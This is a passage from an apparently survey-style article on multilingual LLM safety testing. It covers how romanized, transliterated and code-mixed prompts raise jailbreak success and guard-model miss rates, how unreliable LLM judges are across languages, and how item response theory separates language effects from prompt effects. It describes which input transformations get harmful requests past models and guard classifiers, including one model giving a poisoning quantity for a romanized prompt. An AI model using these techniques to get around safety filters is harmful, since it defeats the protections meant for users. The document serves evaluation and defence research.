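| Mean of the six models | 47.0 | 49.1 | 63.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 | – | – | – |
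| PolyGuard | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 | – | – | – |
| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 | – | – | – |

Romanization clearly makes harmful requests harder to recognise. McNemar's test found a significant loss of classification accuracy in five of the six language models. Command A+ went from right to wrong on 12.7% of prompts and from wrong to right on 0.7%. Llama Guard 3 missed fewer romanized prompts, but only because it flagged more of everything, including 19.8% of the safe ones, up from 1.0% in Bangla script. (Other guard models treat non-Latin script itself as a danger sign.)

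On average, the models helped with a slightly smaller share of requests when the prompts were romanized, but this average combines opposite results. Across four models the share rose from 35.8% to 41.1%, while in TigerLLM and Command A+ it fell by nearly half. Those two also stopped giving suitable answers to most romanized prompts that were merely offensive, which suggests that they did not understand the romanized text. GPT-4.1 mini, in contrast, refused a question about poisoning a fox when it was written in Bangla script but answered the romanized version, giving a quantity.

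The "helped" columns are less reliable than the "missed" ones. The two judges, both language models, agreed on whether a model had complied for only 48.2% of replies, and another model settled the disagreements. They agreed more often on whether a reply was appropriate, though that rate fell from 78.3% in Bangla script to 68.0% in romanized text. Some labels are also doubtful, because Kabir and colleagues counted one source's entire mental-health category as harmful. This could inflate the miss rates in every form, but it is less likely to explain the difference between forms, because each prompt keeps its label. A more serious limitation is that nobody checked the automatic romanizations, and unfamiliar spellings may have made the romanized results worse than they would be with text people typed.

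In *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), the jailbreak success rate across 12 South Asian languages and 12 models fell from 75.5% in native script to 41.6% in romanized text and 48.8% in text that alternated between the two. The attacks surrounded harmless tasks with adversarial instructions, and the models had to state in a fixed format whether they would comply, refuse or abstain. Malformed replies counted as abstentions. A model that abstained because it couldn't read romanized Odia would therefore lower the success rate just as a refusal would. The result is evidence that romanization changes how models follow instructions. It doesn't contradict the finding that harmful requests are harder to recognise in romanized Bangla, because the tasks here were harmless.

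### Is script the cause?

*Minionese* makes the strongest claim about script. It contains 385 harmful requests from AdvBench, each with a harmless counterpart, in 18 languages. The languages are grouped into four resource tiers. Tier 1 includes English and Chinese, and tier 4 includes Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese. Every request appears in four versions. The researchers tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

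| Kind of change | Examples of attack success rates |
|---|---|
| Standard translation | Llama: about 8% on average in tier 1, over 70% in tiers 3 and 4 |
| Translation into the language, back to English and out again | Aya: 51% in Korean, against 14% for standard translation |
| Transliteration into another script | Llama: 99% in Hindi and Korean; Aya and Qwen: 0% in Yoruba |
| Code-mixing, with only the harmful phrase translated | Llama: 85% in Zulu, 82% in Yoruba, 46% in Guaraní |

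Transliteration had the largest effect in well-resourced languages with non-Latin scripts and almost none in languages that already use Latin letters. *Minionese* concludes that script, rather than resource level, drives the effect. The Hindi result on Llama supports this, because the same requests succeeded 15% of the time in Devanagari and 99% when romanized.

However, the benchmark counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, so a confused answer to romanized Hindi raises the rate. The researchers excluded incoherent replies, but their filter checked only language, length and character encoding. The rate of actual help with requests in romanized Bangla rose much less, by about nine points for GPT-4.1 mini.

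"Transliteration" also covers several different operations. Hindi becomes something close to what people type, while Chinese becomes Latin syllables without tone marks, which leaves many words ambiguous. French is converted into a Cyrillic spelling that French speakers don't use. Yoruba already uses Latin letters, so there should be little to convert, yet the attack success rate for Yoruba on Qwen fell from 75% to 0%. If the script stayed the same, a change of script can't explain the drop, and the conversion may have damaged the text.

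The Qwen figures are also inconsistent. Yoruba's rate of 0% is listed as 38 points below the English baseline, which implies an English rate of 38%. Russian is listed as 48 points below the same baseline, which would make its rate negative. Even if only the size of the Russian drop is wrong, a drop still counts against the script explanation, because romanizing a language with a non-Latin script, such as Russian, was supposed to make attacks easier.

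The researchers also tested whether a simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless requests using the models' activations. It could for most languages in the first three tiers, even where the models often complied with harmful requests. In Yoruba and Zulu, its accuracy approached chance in the later layers. The researchers infer that a model's internal signal of harm may be too weak to trigger a refusal, or may be absent. But the main internal measurements used only standard translations, so they don't test the paper's explanations for romanized and code-mixed prompts. They are also only correlational, because the researchers didn't alter the activations to see whether refusals returned, unlike Aziz and colleagues in their study of low-resource languages.

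### Where the second language appears

Code-mixing raised the average miss rate in *BanglaShield* only slightly, from 47.0% to 49.1%, and the effect was similar whether the inserted words were English, Hindi or Urdu. But the remaining words stayed in Bangla script, whereas casual Hindi–English mixing is mostly in Latin letters, according to *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026). *BanglaShield* has no equivalent of the all-Latin version of the market sentence, which combines romanization with mixing.

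*Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025) reports much larger effects on a set of culturally specific prompts. Code-mixing raised the attack success rate from 36.6% to 68.7% in one small open model and by about ten percentage points in two others. The baseline appears to be the original English wording, so the increase could come from the presence of any non-English text rather than from mixing languages specifically.

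Where the translated words appear in a request can matter as much as whether there are any. Zhou and colleagues translated the instruction, the harmful content, or both. Using English, Spanish and Chinese gave them nine combinations, and they tested each on four models.

| Unsafe replies (%) | All English | Instruction in Spanish | Harmful content in Spanish | Both in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
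| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2 | 3.7 | 9.6 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek | 2.1 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 11.1 | 11.6 | 22.6 | 21.6 |

For Mistral and Gemini, translating only the instruction into Spanish left the attack success rate close to the English rate, while translating only the harmful content at least doubled it. Script can't explain the difference, since Spanish and English share an alphabet. The amount of translated text may explain some of it, because the harmful content is usually longer than the instruction. With Chinese, Mistral's two rates were almost equal, at 18.9% with the instruction translated and 19.5% with the content translated.

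These rates come from a language-model judge. Two people later labelled 185 of the replies, and the judge matched the final human labels on 182 for refusal and 178 for unsafe help. No person checked whether the assembled prompts kept their meaning or read naturally.

### One row per language

Most multilingual results have one row for each language, so they don't show differences between scripts within a language. *IndicGuard* (2026), the paper behind one of the guard models in *BanglaShield*, lists accuracies on user prompts between 84% and 87% for English and six Indian languages in one of its results tables. Changing the script within Bangla doubled that guard's miss rate, a far larger difference than any between those rows. A reader who saw only the table would conclude that the guard works about equally well in all seven languages.

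The rate that matters for a service depends on how its users write. If a share $w_f$ of harmful requests arrives in written form $f$, and the guard misses a share $m_f$ of them, the overall miss rate is

$$m = \sum_f w_f\, m_f.$$

If people romanized harmful requests in Bangla as often as the health charity's users romanized Hindi, IndicGuard would miss $0.17 \times 30.3\% + 0.83 \times 62.9\% \approx 57\%$ of the unsafe prompts. A test in Bangla script alone would show a miss rate of 30%. The real shares for Bangla may be quite different, and a tester would need a sample of user messages to estimate them.

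An attacker can try each form of a request, so even a correctly weighted average success rate understates how often a determined attacker could succeed. IndicGuard classified 76.4% of the *BanglaShield* prompts correctly in Bangla script, but only 48.6% correctly in every one of the three forms.

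## What counts as success, and whether judges can tell in every language

Guard models and judges both read a text and decide whether it is harmful, and testers often use the same kinds of classifier for both. IndicGuard missed twice as many harmful Bangla prompts when the text was romanized. A judge with the same weakness would miss harmful replies in romanized Bangla, so the system under test would look safer there than it is. A judge also needs a definition of harm, and many studies don't give one.

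### What the judge looks for

Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on a classifier or judge model, in which case "success" depends on what the builder of that model considered harmful.

Suppose an attacker asks a model for fake news, and it writes a headline about a pizza-powered car with a note that the story is false. A judge that searches for refusal phrases counts this as a success because it finds none, but a person may consider the reply harmless. Wan and colleagues distinguish between doing what the request asked and producing something that could cause harm. Under their rule, a reply to a weapons or hacking request counts as a success if it gives steps, even if the steps wouldn't work, while fake news counts only if it could plausibly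 do damage.

To see how much the judge matters, they attacked two small Llama models with GCG on the 520 AdvBench requests, and one of them labelled all 1,040 replies. By these labels the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3, or 48 times in all. The eight automated judges agreed with each other on 928 replies, nearly all of them obvious failures. The other 112 replies contained 39 of the 48 successes. Four of the judges made quite different mistakes:

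| Judge | Successes missed (of 48) | Other replies counted as successes | Resulting rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6 |
| Human labels | – | – | 4.6 |

OpenAI Moderation gave an attack success rate within a percentage point of the rate from human labels, but only 13 of the 58 replies it counted as successes were also labeled successes by humans. It scores the reply without the request, and it flagged many refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons.

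Two judges also gave opposite results about which model was weaker. The HarmBench classifier put the attack success rate at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, mainly because it missed fake news and fake reviews written by Llama 3. OpenAI Moderation put the rates at 3.5% and 7.7%. Only the OpenAI Moderation difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and the human labels showed little difference between the models. When a judge gives scores, the success rate also depends on the cutoff. For one judge that rated replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or higher counted as success and 1.3% if only a 5 counted.

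All the prompts in this experiment were in English. Another annotator might have classified some responses differently, and this one found it hard to tell whether claims about unfamiliar countries were false. That problem would be worse with prompts about local frauds or politics, where a judge may need to know the place as well as the language.

### Replies that neither refuse nor help

A judge with only two labels must count a confused reply as either a successful attack or a failed one. A model that can't read Yoruba therefore looks dangerous if every reply that isn't a refusal counts as a success, as it does for the *Minionese* judge, and safe if only harmful content counts.

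*TukaBench* therefore used three labels. A reply is "jailbroken" if it gives the harmful help, "refused" if it declines, and "deflected" if it does neither, usually because the model didn't understand the request. GPT-4.1 assigned the labels. The table compares plain harmful prompts in English with the average for six African languages.

| (%) | Jailbroken: English | Jailbroken: African | Refused: English | Refused: African | Deflected: English | Deflected: African |
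|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 56.3 | 17.8 | 3.8 | 44.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 | 32.6 | 81.0 | 43.4 | 5.0 | 24.0 |
| Grok-4 | 23.1 | 9.0 | 72.1 | 78.7 | 4.8 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 | 2.4 | 76.0 | 53.6 | 21.9 | 44.0 |
| Average of all models | 15.8 | 17.2 | 78.1 | 62.7 | 6.1 | 20.1 |

GPT-3.5 had almost the same attack success rate in English and the African languages, yet it refused less than a third as often in the African languages. On average, the success rate rose by only 1.4 percentage points outside English. If every reply that isn't a refusal counted as a success, the rise for the same replies would be 15.4 points, from 21.9% to 37.3%.

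The languages also change places depending on the label. Native speakers labelled the replies of five models to the same 50 prompts in each language:

| Human labels (%) | Refused | Jailbroken | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6 | 29.2 | 9.2 |
| Hausa | 42.8 | 47.6 | 9.6 |
| Chichewa | 36.4 | 41.6 | 22.0 |
| Yoruba | 26.8 | 34.4 | 38.8 |
| Igbo | 26.8 | 22.0 | 51.2 |
| Amharic | 15.2 | 21.6 | 63.2 |

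Amharic has the lowest attack success rate and also the lowest refusal rate. If the next version of a model understands Amharic better, some deflections may become harmful replies. Something like this happened between Grok-3 and Grok-4.3 on one set of Amharic prompts. Deflections fell from 50.2% to 27.4% and refusals rose from 36.7% to 54.2%, but the attack success rate also rose, from 13.1% to 18.4%. A tester who recorded only the attack success rate would have concluded that the safeguards had got worse.

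Deflection doesn't always mean that a model failed to understand the prompt, though, because the judge was also told to use that label for evasive and incomplete replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the English prompts, which it surely understood. Harmless prompts give a better estimate of misunderstanding, since a model has less reason to evade them. GPT-4o deflected 13% of the harmless prompts in English and 15% in Swahili, but 39% in Amharic and 40% in Yoruba. Mixing English words into the harmful African-language prompts also reduced deflection, as one would expect if the models had been struggling with the language.

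Tang, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2025) scored refusal and relevance separately in *A Framework to Assess Multilingual Vulnerabilities of LLMs*. They machine-translated harmful prompts into seven languages, disguised them with known jailbreaks, and had a language model score the replies of six models from 0 to 1. GPT-4's refusal score fell from 0.89 in English to 0.27 in Sinhala, but its relevance score in Sinhala was only 0.14, and GPT-3.5's was 0.04. Many of the replies that weren't refusals had little to do with the request. Tang and colleagues conclude that weaknesses in low-resource languages often pose minimal risk, because the replies are incoherent.

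That is partly fair for the models tested. An average relevance of 0.14 could mean that every reply was nearly useless, or that about one in seven was fully on topic and the rest were nonsense, which would be much more worrying. Poor language ability also can't explain all the low scores, because Llama 3 scored just 0.18 for relevance in English. Gemini 1.5 scored 0.82 for relevance in Sinhala and 0.91 for refusal, so its greater ability in the language came with a high refusal score.

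### How often judges agree with people

Three labels are more informative than two, but they also give a judge more ways to be wrong. *TukaBench* had three native speakers label each of 1,500 replies and compared three judges with the majority label.

| Agreement with human majority (%) | Swahili | Hausa | Chichewa | Yoruba | Igbo | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8 | 69.5 | 66.1 | 60.6 | 57.8 | 57.0 |
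| Gemini 3.5 | 75.3 | 75.7 | 71.2 | 67.3 | 64.7 | 62.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.0 | 73.6 | 67.6 | 69.0 | 67.1 | 60.1 |

These figures are low. A judge that called every Amharic reply "deflected" without reading it would have matched the human labels about as often as GPT-4.1 did. *TukaBench* suggests that the Ge'ez script may be the cause, but Amharic was the only language in the test with a non-Latin script, so the cause could be something else about Amharic. Human annotators also found the Amharic replies hard to label. All three chose different labels on 14% of them, compared with 6% across all six languages.

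The judge may also be missing many successes. Annotators labelled 32.7% of the sampled replies as jailbroken, while GPT-4.1 labelled an average of about 18% as jailbroken on the full set of prompts, for the same five models and six languages. The researchers describe the sample as representative, but it has only 50 prompts, so harder prompts may account for part of the difference.

The joint government exercise led by Singapore also compared its judge with human annotators. The participating institutes translated over 6,000 prompts and had people label the replies in all ten languages. The slight lag that Vij and colleagues found outside English is based on those labels. The judge, a third language model, disagreed with the annotators most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In Cantonese, English,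 Kiswahili and Malay, it disagreed in at most 5% of cases.

This order doesn't follow resource level, since Japanese has far more text than Kiswahili. Several features of the exercise help to explain it:

- The prompts differed. Jailbreak attempts caused the most disagreements in every non-English language that had them, and the Cantonese set had none.
- The replies weren't always in the language of the prompt. On the main Japanese set, 62% of the outputs were in English, so the Japanese figure can't be purely a measure of how well the judge reads Japanese.
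- Refusals take different forms. In Farsi they often began with an explanation, because a flat "no" can seem rude, and the judge missed refusals that didn't come at the start of the reply.
- The French annotators and the judge agreed on whether a reply was acceptable 97% of the time. They disagreed more about whether it was a refusal, so the 8.3% figure makes the judge look worse at recognising harm in French than it was.

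The judge and the annotators disagreed most often about replies that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The judge often accepted these replies, and the annotators usually didn't. But the annotators weren't consistent across languages. The Cantonese annotator followed the guidelines in accepting instructions for making fake videos of a public figure because they came with a disclaimer, but noted doubts about that rule. French and English annotators sometimes disagreed about whether equally detailed replies were actionable, and in Korean the same reviewer sometimes changed their mind on a second reading. An apparent gap between two languages can therefore come from the annotators as well as from the judge.

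In a much smaller check, *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (Shin and Hwang, 2026) compared two automated judges with human labels on 50 prompts per language and found much lower agreement in Swahili than in Korean. Qwen3Guard, a guard model, agreed with people on 100% of the Korean replies, 86% of the Bengali and Telugu ones and 70% of the Swahili ones. Gemma 3, prompted to act as a guard, agreed on 88% in Korean and 64% in Swahili. Even with only 50 replies per language, chance is unlikely to explain Qwen3Guard's drop, because the 95% intervals are about 93–100% in Korean and 56–81% in Swahili. However, the annotators read Korean translations made by GPT-5, so some of the Swahili errors may come from the translation.

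Their main results show what such a drop can do to a finding. On the MultiJail prompts, the two judges scored the same small Llama model as follows:

| Unsafe replies (%) | Korean | Bengali | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 as judge | 37.8 | 42.8 | 47.4 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3Guard as judge | 36.1 | 36.6 | 42.8 | 14.7 |

Swahili has the highest attack success rate of the four languages according to one judge and by far the lowest according to the other. The two rates differ by 41 points, so the judges must have labeled at least 41% of the Swahili replies differently, and one of them was wrong each time.

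Some checks are more reassuring. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with human annotators on an average of more than 92% of 1,280 replies across ten languages. But agreement could still be poor in one language, and a disagreement rate of about 8% is large compared with the paper's attack success rates, many of which are below 5%. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a test of persuasive jailbreaks in Indian languages, the judge agreed with native speakers more often on whether a reply was safe than on how harmful it was.

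A tester who wants to distinguish three outcomes could therefore ask two yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply addresses the request and whether it gives harmful help. The Japanese team in the joint exercise did something similar, asking one question about acceptability and one about refusal.

### How a judge's errors change the rate

Overall agreement isn't enough to work out how wrong a measured rate is, because the two kinds of mistake push it in opposite directions. Missed successes lower the rate and false alarms raise it. Let $\theta$ be the true attack success rate. Let $q_1$ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of real successes that it counts, and $q_0$ its specificity, the share of all other replies that it correctly leaves out. Real successes make up a share $\theta$ of the replies, and the judge counts $q_1$ of them. The remaining share is $1-\theta$, and the judge wrongly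 counts $1-q_0$ of those. The observed rate $p$ is the sum:

$$p = q_1\,\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

Take an invented system that is equally unsafe in English and Kiswahili, with a true rate of 10% in both. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98 in English, but only 0.70 and 0.90 in Kiswahili. With 1,000 replies in each language:

| | English | Kiswahili |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 100 | 100 |
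| Harmful replies that the judge counts | 95 | 70 |
| Other replies that the judge counts by mistake | 18 | 90 |
| Observed attack success rate | 11.3% | 16.0% |

The observed rate is 4.7 points higher in Kiswahili although there is no real difference. More than half of the Kiswahili "successes" are false alarms. Adding prompts makes the false difference look more convincing, because the margin of error shrinks while the gap stays the same size. With 1,000 replies per language, the gap would already be highly significant (p ≈ 0.002) in a standard test that treats the two samples as independent.

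Judges can hide a real gap just as easily. In the joint exercise, the Japanese annotators found 81 unacceptable replies among 400 from one model, and the judge caught 41 of them. For the other model it caught 11 of 30. It raised no false alarms in either case, so it put the two models at 10.3% and 2.8% when the human rates were 20.3% and 7.5%. A judge that missed half the successes in Kiswahili and raised no false alarms would report 10% for a true rate of 20%. Beside the 11.3% for English, Kiswahili would look slightly safer. (The Japanese annotators could see the judge's labels while they worked, which may have made them slower to overrule it and could explain the lack of false alarms.)

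When true attack success rates are very low, the judge's specificity matters most. A judge with a specificity of 0.98 would produce a measured rate of 2% for a system that never fails. Anthropic measured a rate of 0.47% for Claude Fable 5.1 on its consumer site, so its judge must have wrongly flagged fewer than about one harmless reply in 200. The judge could still have missed any number of harmful replies.

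If the tester knows both error rates, solving the equation for $\theta$ recovers the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

For Kiswahili this gives $(0.16 + 0.90 - 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 - 1) = 0.10$, as it should. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges and estimates the two error rates from a sample of replies that people have labelled.

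The correction works badly with a weak judge. Its denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, and dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the estimates (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*). A tester also can't safely use error rates measured elsewhere. For example, the English error rates would give a corrected Kiswahili figure of 15.1%, hardly better than the raw 16.0%.

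Fiedler studied borrowing a judge's error rates between models, using questions from a multiple-choice benchmark. On the biology questions, the denominator for one judge was 0.09 with one model's answers and 0.38 with another's, and a comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. In the data labeled by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier caught 17 of 22 successful attacks on Llama 2 but only 10 of 26 on Llama 3. Correcting both models with the pooled error rates raises Llama 2's attack success rate from 4.4% to 6.9% and Llama 3's from 1.9% to 2.4%. This widens the gap between them, although the human labels put Llama 3 slightly higher. A judge's accuracy probably varies at least as much between languages as between two similar models in English.

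### Human samples, more judges and translation

Testers need human labels in every language they report, and many studies skip this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used language models as judges, mostly in several languages and on a wide range of tasks. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with people or reference answers in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One team built a judge for five languages but checked it only on English ratings. In three papers, researchers used a judge on text in low-resource languages without any such check.

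Human labeling needn't be prohibitively expensive. *TukaBench* paid each annotator $0.20 per reply, so three labels for each of its 1,500 replies came to about $900. Finding native speakers willing to read harmful text may be harder than paying them, especially for languages with fewer speakers.

How the tester uses the labels also matters. Suppose the judge scores 500 replies in a language and people label another 100, with a true rate of 10%. About ten of the 100 will be harmful, which is very few for estimating sensitivity. Fiedler recommends looking at a method called PPI++, which starts from the human rate $\bar{Y}$ and adjusts it by comparing the judge's rate on the large set, $\hat{p}_{\text{test}}$, with its rate on the human-labelled set, $\hat{p}_{\text{cal}}$:

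$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{test}} - \hat{p}_{\text{cal}}).$$

The weight $\lambda$ is small when the judge is poor, so a bad judge has little influence. With the two judges from the invented example, the approximate margins of error at 95% confidence are:

| Margin of error (percentage points) | English judge | Kiswahili judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's rate with the 1978 correction | ±4.3 | ±11.7 |
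| The 100 human labels alone | ±5.9 | ±5.9 |
| PPI++ | ±3.5 | ±5.3 |

In Kiswahili, the corrected judge gives a much less precise estimate than the 100 human labels alone, and even PPI++ improves on those labels only slightly. Automated judging saves the most work in English, where human labels are easiest to get.

Human labels can be unreliable too. Annotators should work without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name, as the Japanese team recommended after its annotators had seen both. At least two people per language should label some of the same replies, since otherwise one annotator's strictness can be mistaken for a difference between languages. Where native speakers often disagree, as they did in Amharic, the tester should publish how their labels split, because no judge can agree with all of them.

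Using several judges is cheaper than human annotation and can show where human annotators are most needed. Shin and Hwang's two judges differed by less than 2 points in Korean but by 41 in Swahili. Yet 15 of the 33 papers in the survey used judges from a single model family. Choosing one judge for all languages may not work well, since each of the three in *TukaBench* agreed best with people in at least one language. But judges can also make the same mistake. If all of them mark harmful instructions as safe because a polite warning comes first, adding another will not reveal the error, and a majority vote will make the wrong verdict look more certain.

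Testers can also translate the replies into English before judging them, as the 2023 GPT-4 and MultiJail studies did. The judge then works in the language it reads best, and one set of English-speaking annotators can check every language against the same standard. But translators tend to turn broken text into sensible text. In the joint exercise, one model answered a Telugu question about a woman's biological parents with text that the annotators found incomprehensible. Their estimated English translation is mostly a fluent account of a film star's career. Someone who read only the English would think the model had written readable Telugu and invented a biography. Native speakers have to read a sample of the original replies to catch such cases, and they could label those replies directly instead.

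## Whether the model, the prompt or the language explains a failure

Attack success rates measure how often a system fails in each language but don't identify the cause, even if every reply is judged correctly. Suppose 6% of replies are harmful in English and 15% in Swahili. The system's safeguards may be weaker for all Swahili prompts, or a few badly translated prompts may account for the whole difference. Zhang, Patel, Truong and Koyejo tried to separate such causes in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, using a statistical method from school testing.

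### Item response theory

A pupil who scores 60% on a hard exam may know more than one who scores 70% on an easy exam. Item response theory deals with this by estimating each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the full record of who answered what correctly. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the pupil's ability $\theta$ and the question's difficulty $b$:

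$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta - b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and if ability is two units higher, it is 88%. Many versions also multiply the gap by a discrimination parameter, which is large when a question sharply separates strong pupils from weak ones.

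A prompt that becomes unusually hard to refuse in one language is similar to what psychologists call differential item functioning, where a question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. For example, pupils who have never seen cricket may struggle with a sum about cricket scores even if they are good at arithmetic.

### Six quantities behind one reply

Zhang and colleagues put language models in place of pupils, harmful prompts in place of questions and safe replies in place of correct answers. The chance that model $j$ replies safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is

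$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big).$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta_j$ | The model's general robustness | Safer |
| $\delta_{jL}$ | How much more or less robust this model is in this language | Safer |
| $\beta_i$ | How hard the prompt is to handle safely | Less safe |
| $\gamma_L$ | How much harder the language is for all models and prompts | Less safe |
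| $\tau_{iL}$ | How much harder this prompt is in this language, beyond the general effect | Less safe |
| $\alpha_i$ | How sharply the prompt separates robust models from weak ones | Steeper change in either direction |

English is the reference language, so $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero for English. In an invented example, a model has a robustness of 1 and a prompt has a hardness of −2, which makes the prompt fairly easy to refuse. With $\alpha = 1$, the number in the square brackets is 3 in English.

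| Case | Number in brackets | Chance of a safe reply |
|---|---|---|
| English | 3.0 | 95.3% |
| Another language, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 2.5 | 92.4% |
| The same language, with $\tau = 2$ for this prompt | 0.5 | 62.2% |
| The same language, with $\tau = 0$ and $\delta = 1$ for this model | 3.5 | 97.1% |

The language effect alone raises the failure rate from about 5% to 8%, while the gap specific to this prompt raises it to 38%. A developer would need to check the prompt and its translation before paying for more safety training in the language. In the last case, the model is safer in the other language than in English, even though that language is harder for models in general.

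### Anchor prompts

If we add 0.3 to $\gamma$ for Swahili and subtract 0.3 from $\tau$ for every Swahili prompt, every probability the formula predicts stays the same. We therefore can't determine from the replies, however many we collect, whether Swahili is harder in general or whether each prompt happens to be harder in Swahili.

To separate the effect of language from that of individual prompts, the researchers use anchor prompts, which seem to work the same way in every language. By assumption, they constrain $\tau$ to be close to zero for these prompts. Any remaining difference between English and Swahili on the anchors counts as the language effect, and the gaps for the other prompts are measured relative to it.

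Standard procedures for finding anchors failed. After Zhang and colleagues set aside prompts that were nearly always safe or nearly always unsafe, no prompt behaved consistently enough in all ten languages to pass. They instead ranked prompts by Lord's chi-squared statistic, which compares a prompt's estimated parameters between languages, and chose 40 relatively stable ones out of 315. These were also steadier than the rejected candidates under two other methods. But one of those methods still flagged anchors in an average of three of the nine non-English languages, compared with 5.6 for the other candidates.

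They also tested the selection on simulated data, where they knew which prompts had gaps. When half the prompts had gaps, equally often in each direction, only 4% of the chosen anchors were faulty. When the gaps resembled those in the real data, 27% were. When every gap made the prompt less safe outside English, 60% were faulty, slightly worse than choosing at random. The method is therefore weakest when translation makes many prompts less safe and hardly any safer, which is the situation that would worry a tester most. Some of the prompt-specific gaps would then look like a general language effect.

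### The experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI on the 315 MultiJail requests, undisguised, in all ten languages. Most were small or inexpensive versions, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran each model with up to four combinations of temperature and top-p, a setting that limits the choice of the next token to the most likely ones. Each of the 61 resulting configurations answered every prompt ten times in every language, for about 1.9 million replies.

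GPT-5.2 scored the replies from 1, for directly usable harmful instructions, to 5, for a clear refusal, with 0 for invalid replies. The researchers reduced these scores to safe or unsafe. Two people checked 300 replies, 30 in each language, and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% and 97% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.96 for English and 0.73 for Bengali and Chinese. Thirty replies per language are too few to rank the languages by how well GPT-5.2 judged them, but the Bengali results should have wider error margins than the English ones.

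### When English is the least safe language

Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed more often in English than in any of the other nine languages. The raw success rates give the same count as the fitted formula, so this result doesn't depend on the anchors.

All 16 Grok configurations are among the 22. The table gives their combined results, with about 50,000 replies per language. The second column leaves out replies that xAI's interface blocked and replies in which the model clearly failed to understand the language.

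| Unsafe replies from Grok (%) | As measured | Without blocked and non-comprehending replies |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0 | 22.3 |
| Javanese | 15.4 | 16.1 |
| Swahili | 14.7 | 15.0 |
| Bengali | 12.3 | 12.5 |

Failure to understand the prompts explains little of the difference between languages. A language model that audited the replies found 2,040 in Javanese that showed a failure to understand. Even if all of them had been harmful, the attack success rate in Javanese would have stayed below 20%. The gap between languages was widest in the Grok versions that answer without first writing out their reasoning, where the rate was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. In the Grok versions that reason first, the rates were 10.0% and 6.8%.

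The audit counted only obvious failures, such as a request for a translation or a reply on an unrelated subject. A model that understands a Bengali request may still write a vaguer answer in Bengali than it would in English, and a judge looking for usable instructions may call that answer safe. *IndicSafeEval* reports that the average attack success rate for Punjabi requests about illegal activity rose from 68.9% to 82.2% when models were required to answer in English. The requests were still in Punjabi, so a plausible reason for the rise is that the models write better in English. Nobody has run that check on the Grok replies.

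Refusal rates would also help, since a model can have a low attack success rate even when it seldom refuses. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern for several low-resource languages in models that accept both text and images. If Grok's lower attack success rate in Bengali comes from better safeguards, it should refuse more often in Bengali than in English.

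Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know why Grok behaves this way. They considered whether prompts written in English work best in English, but argue that unfamiliar translated wording should make models less safe. This argument is weak because clumsy wording can also make a harmful request less effective. They also argue that the wording can't explain why model families differ, since every model received the same prompts. This argument is better, though families may react differently to the same clumsy wording. The researchers suggest that developers may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently, which would fit the split between families but remains a guess.

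### Gaps in single prompts

The general language effect was at most about 0.7 on the formula's scale, while the largest prompt-specific gaps were above 8. Large gaps were most common in Javanese and Swahili, the languages with the least text, where 44% and 34% of non-anchor prompts had a gap ($\tau$) larger than the general language effect. The share was 17% to 27% in the other seven languages.

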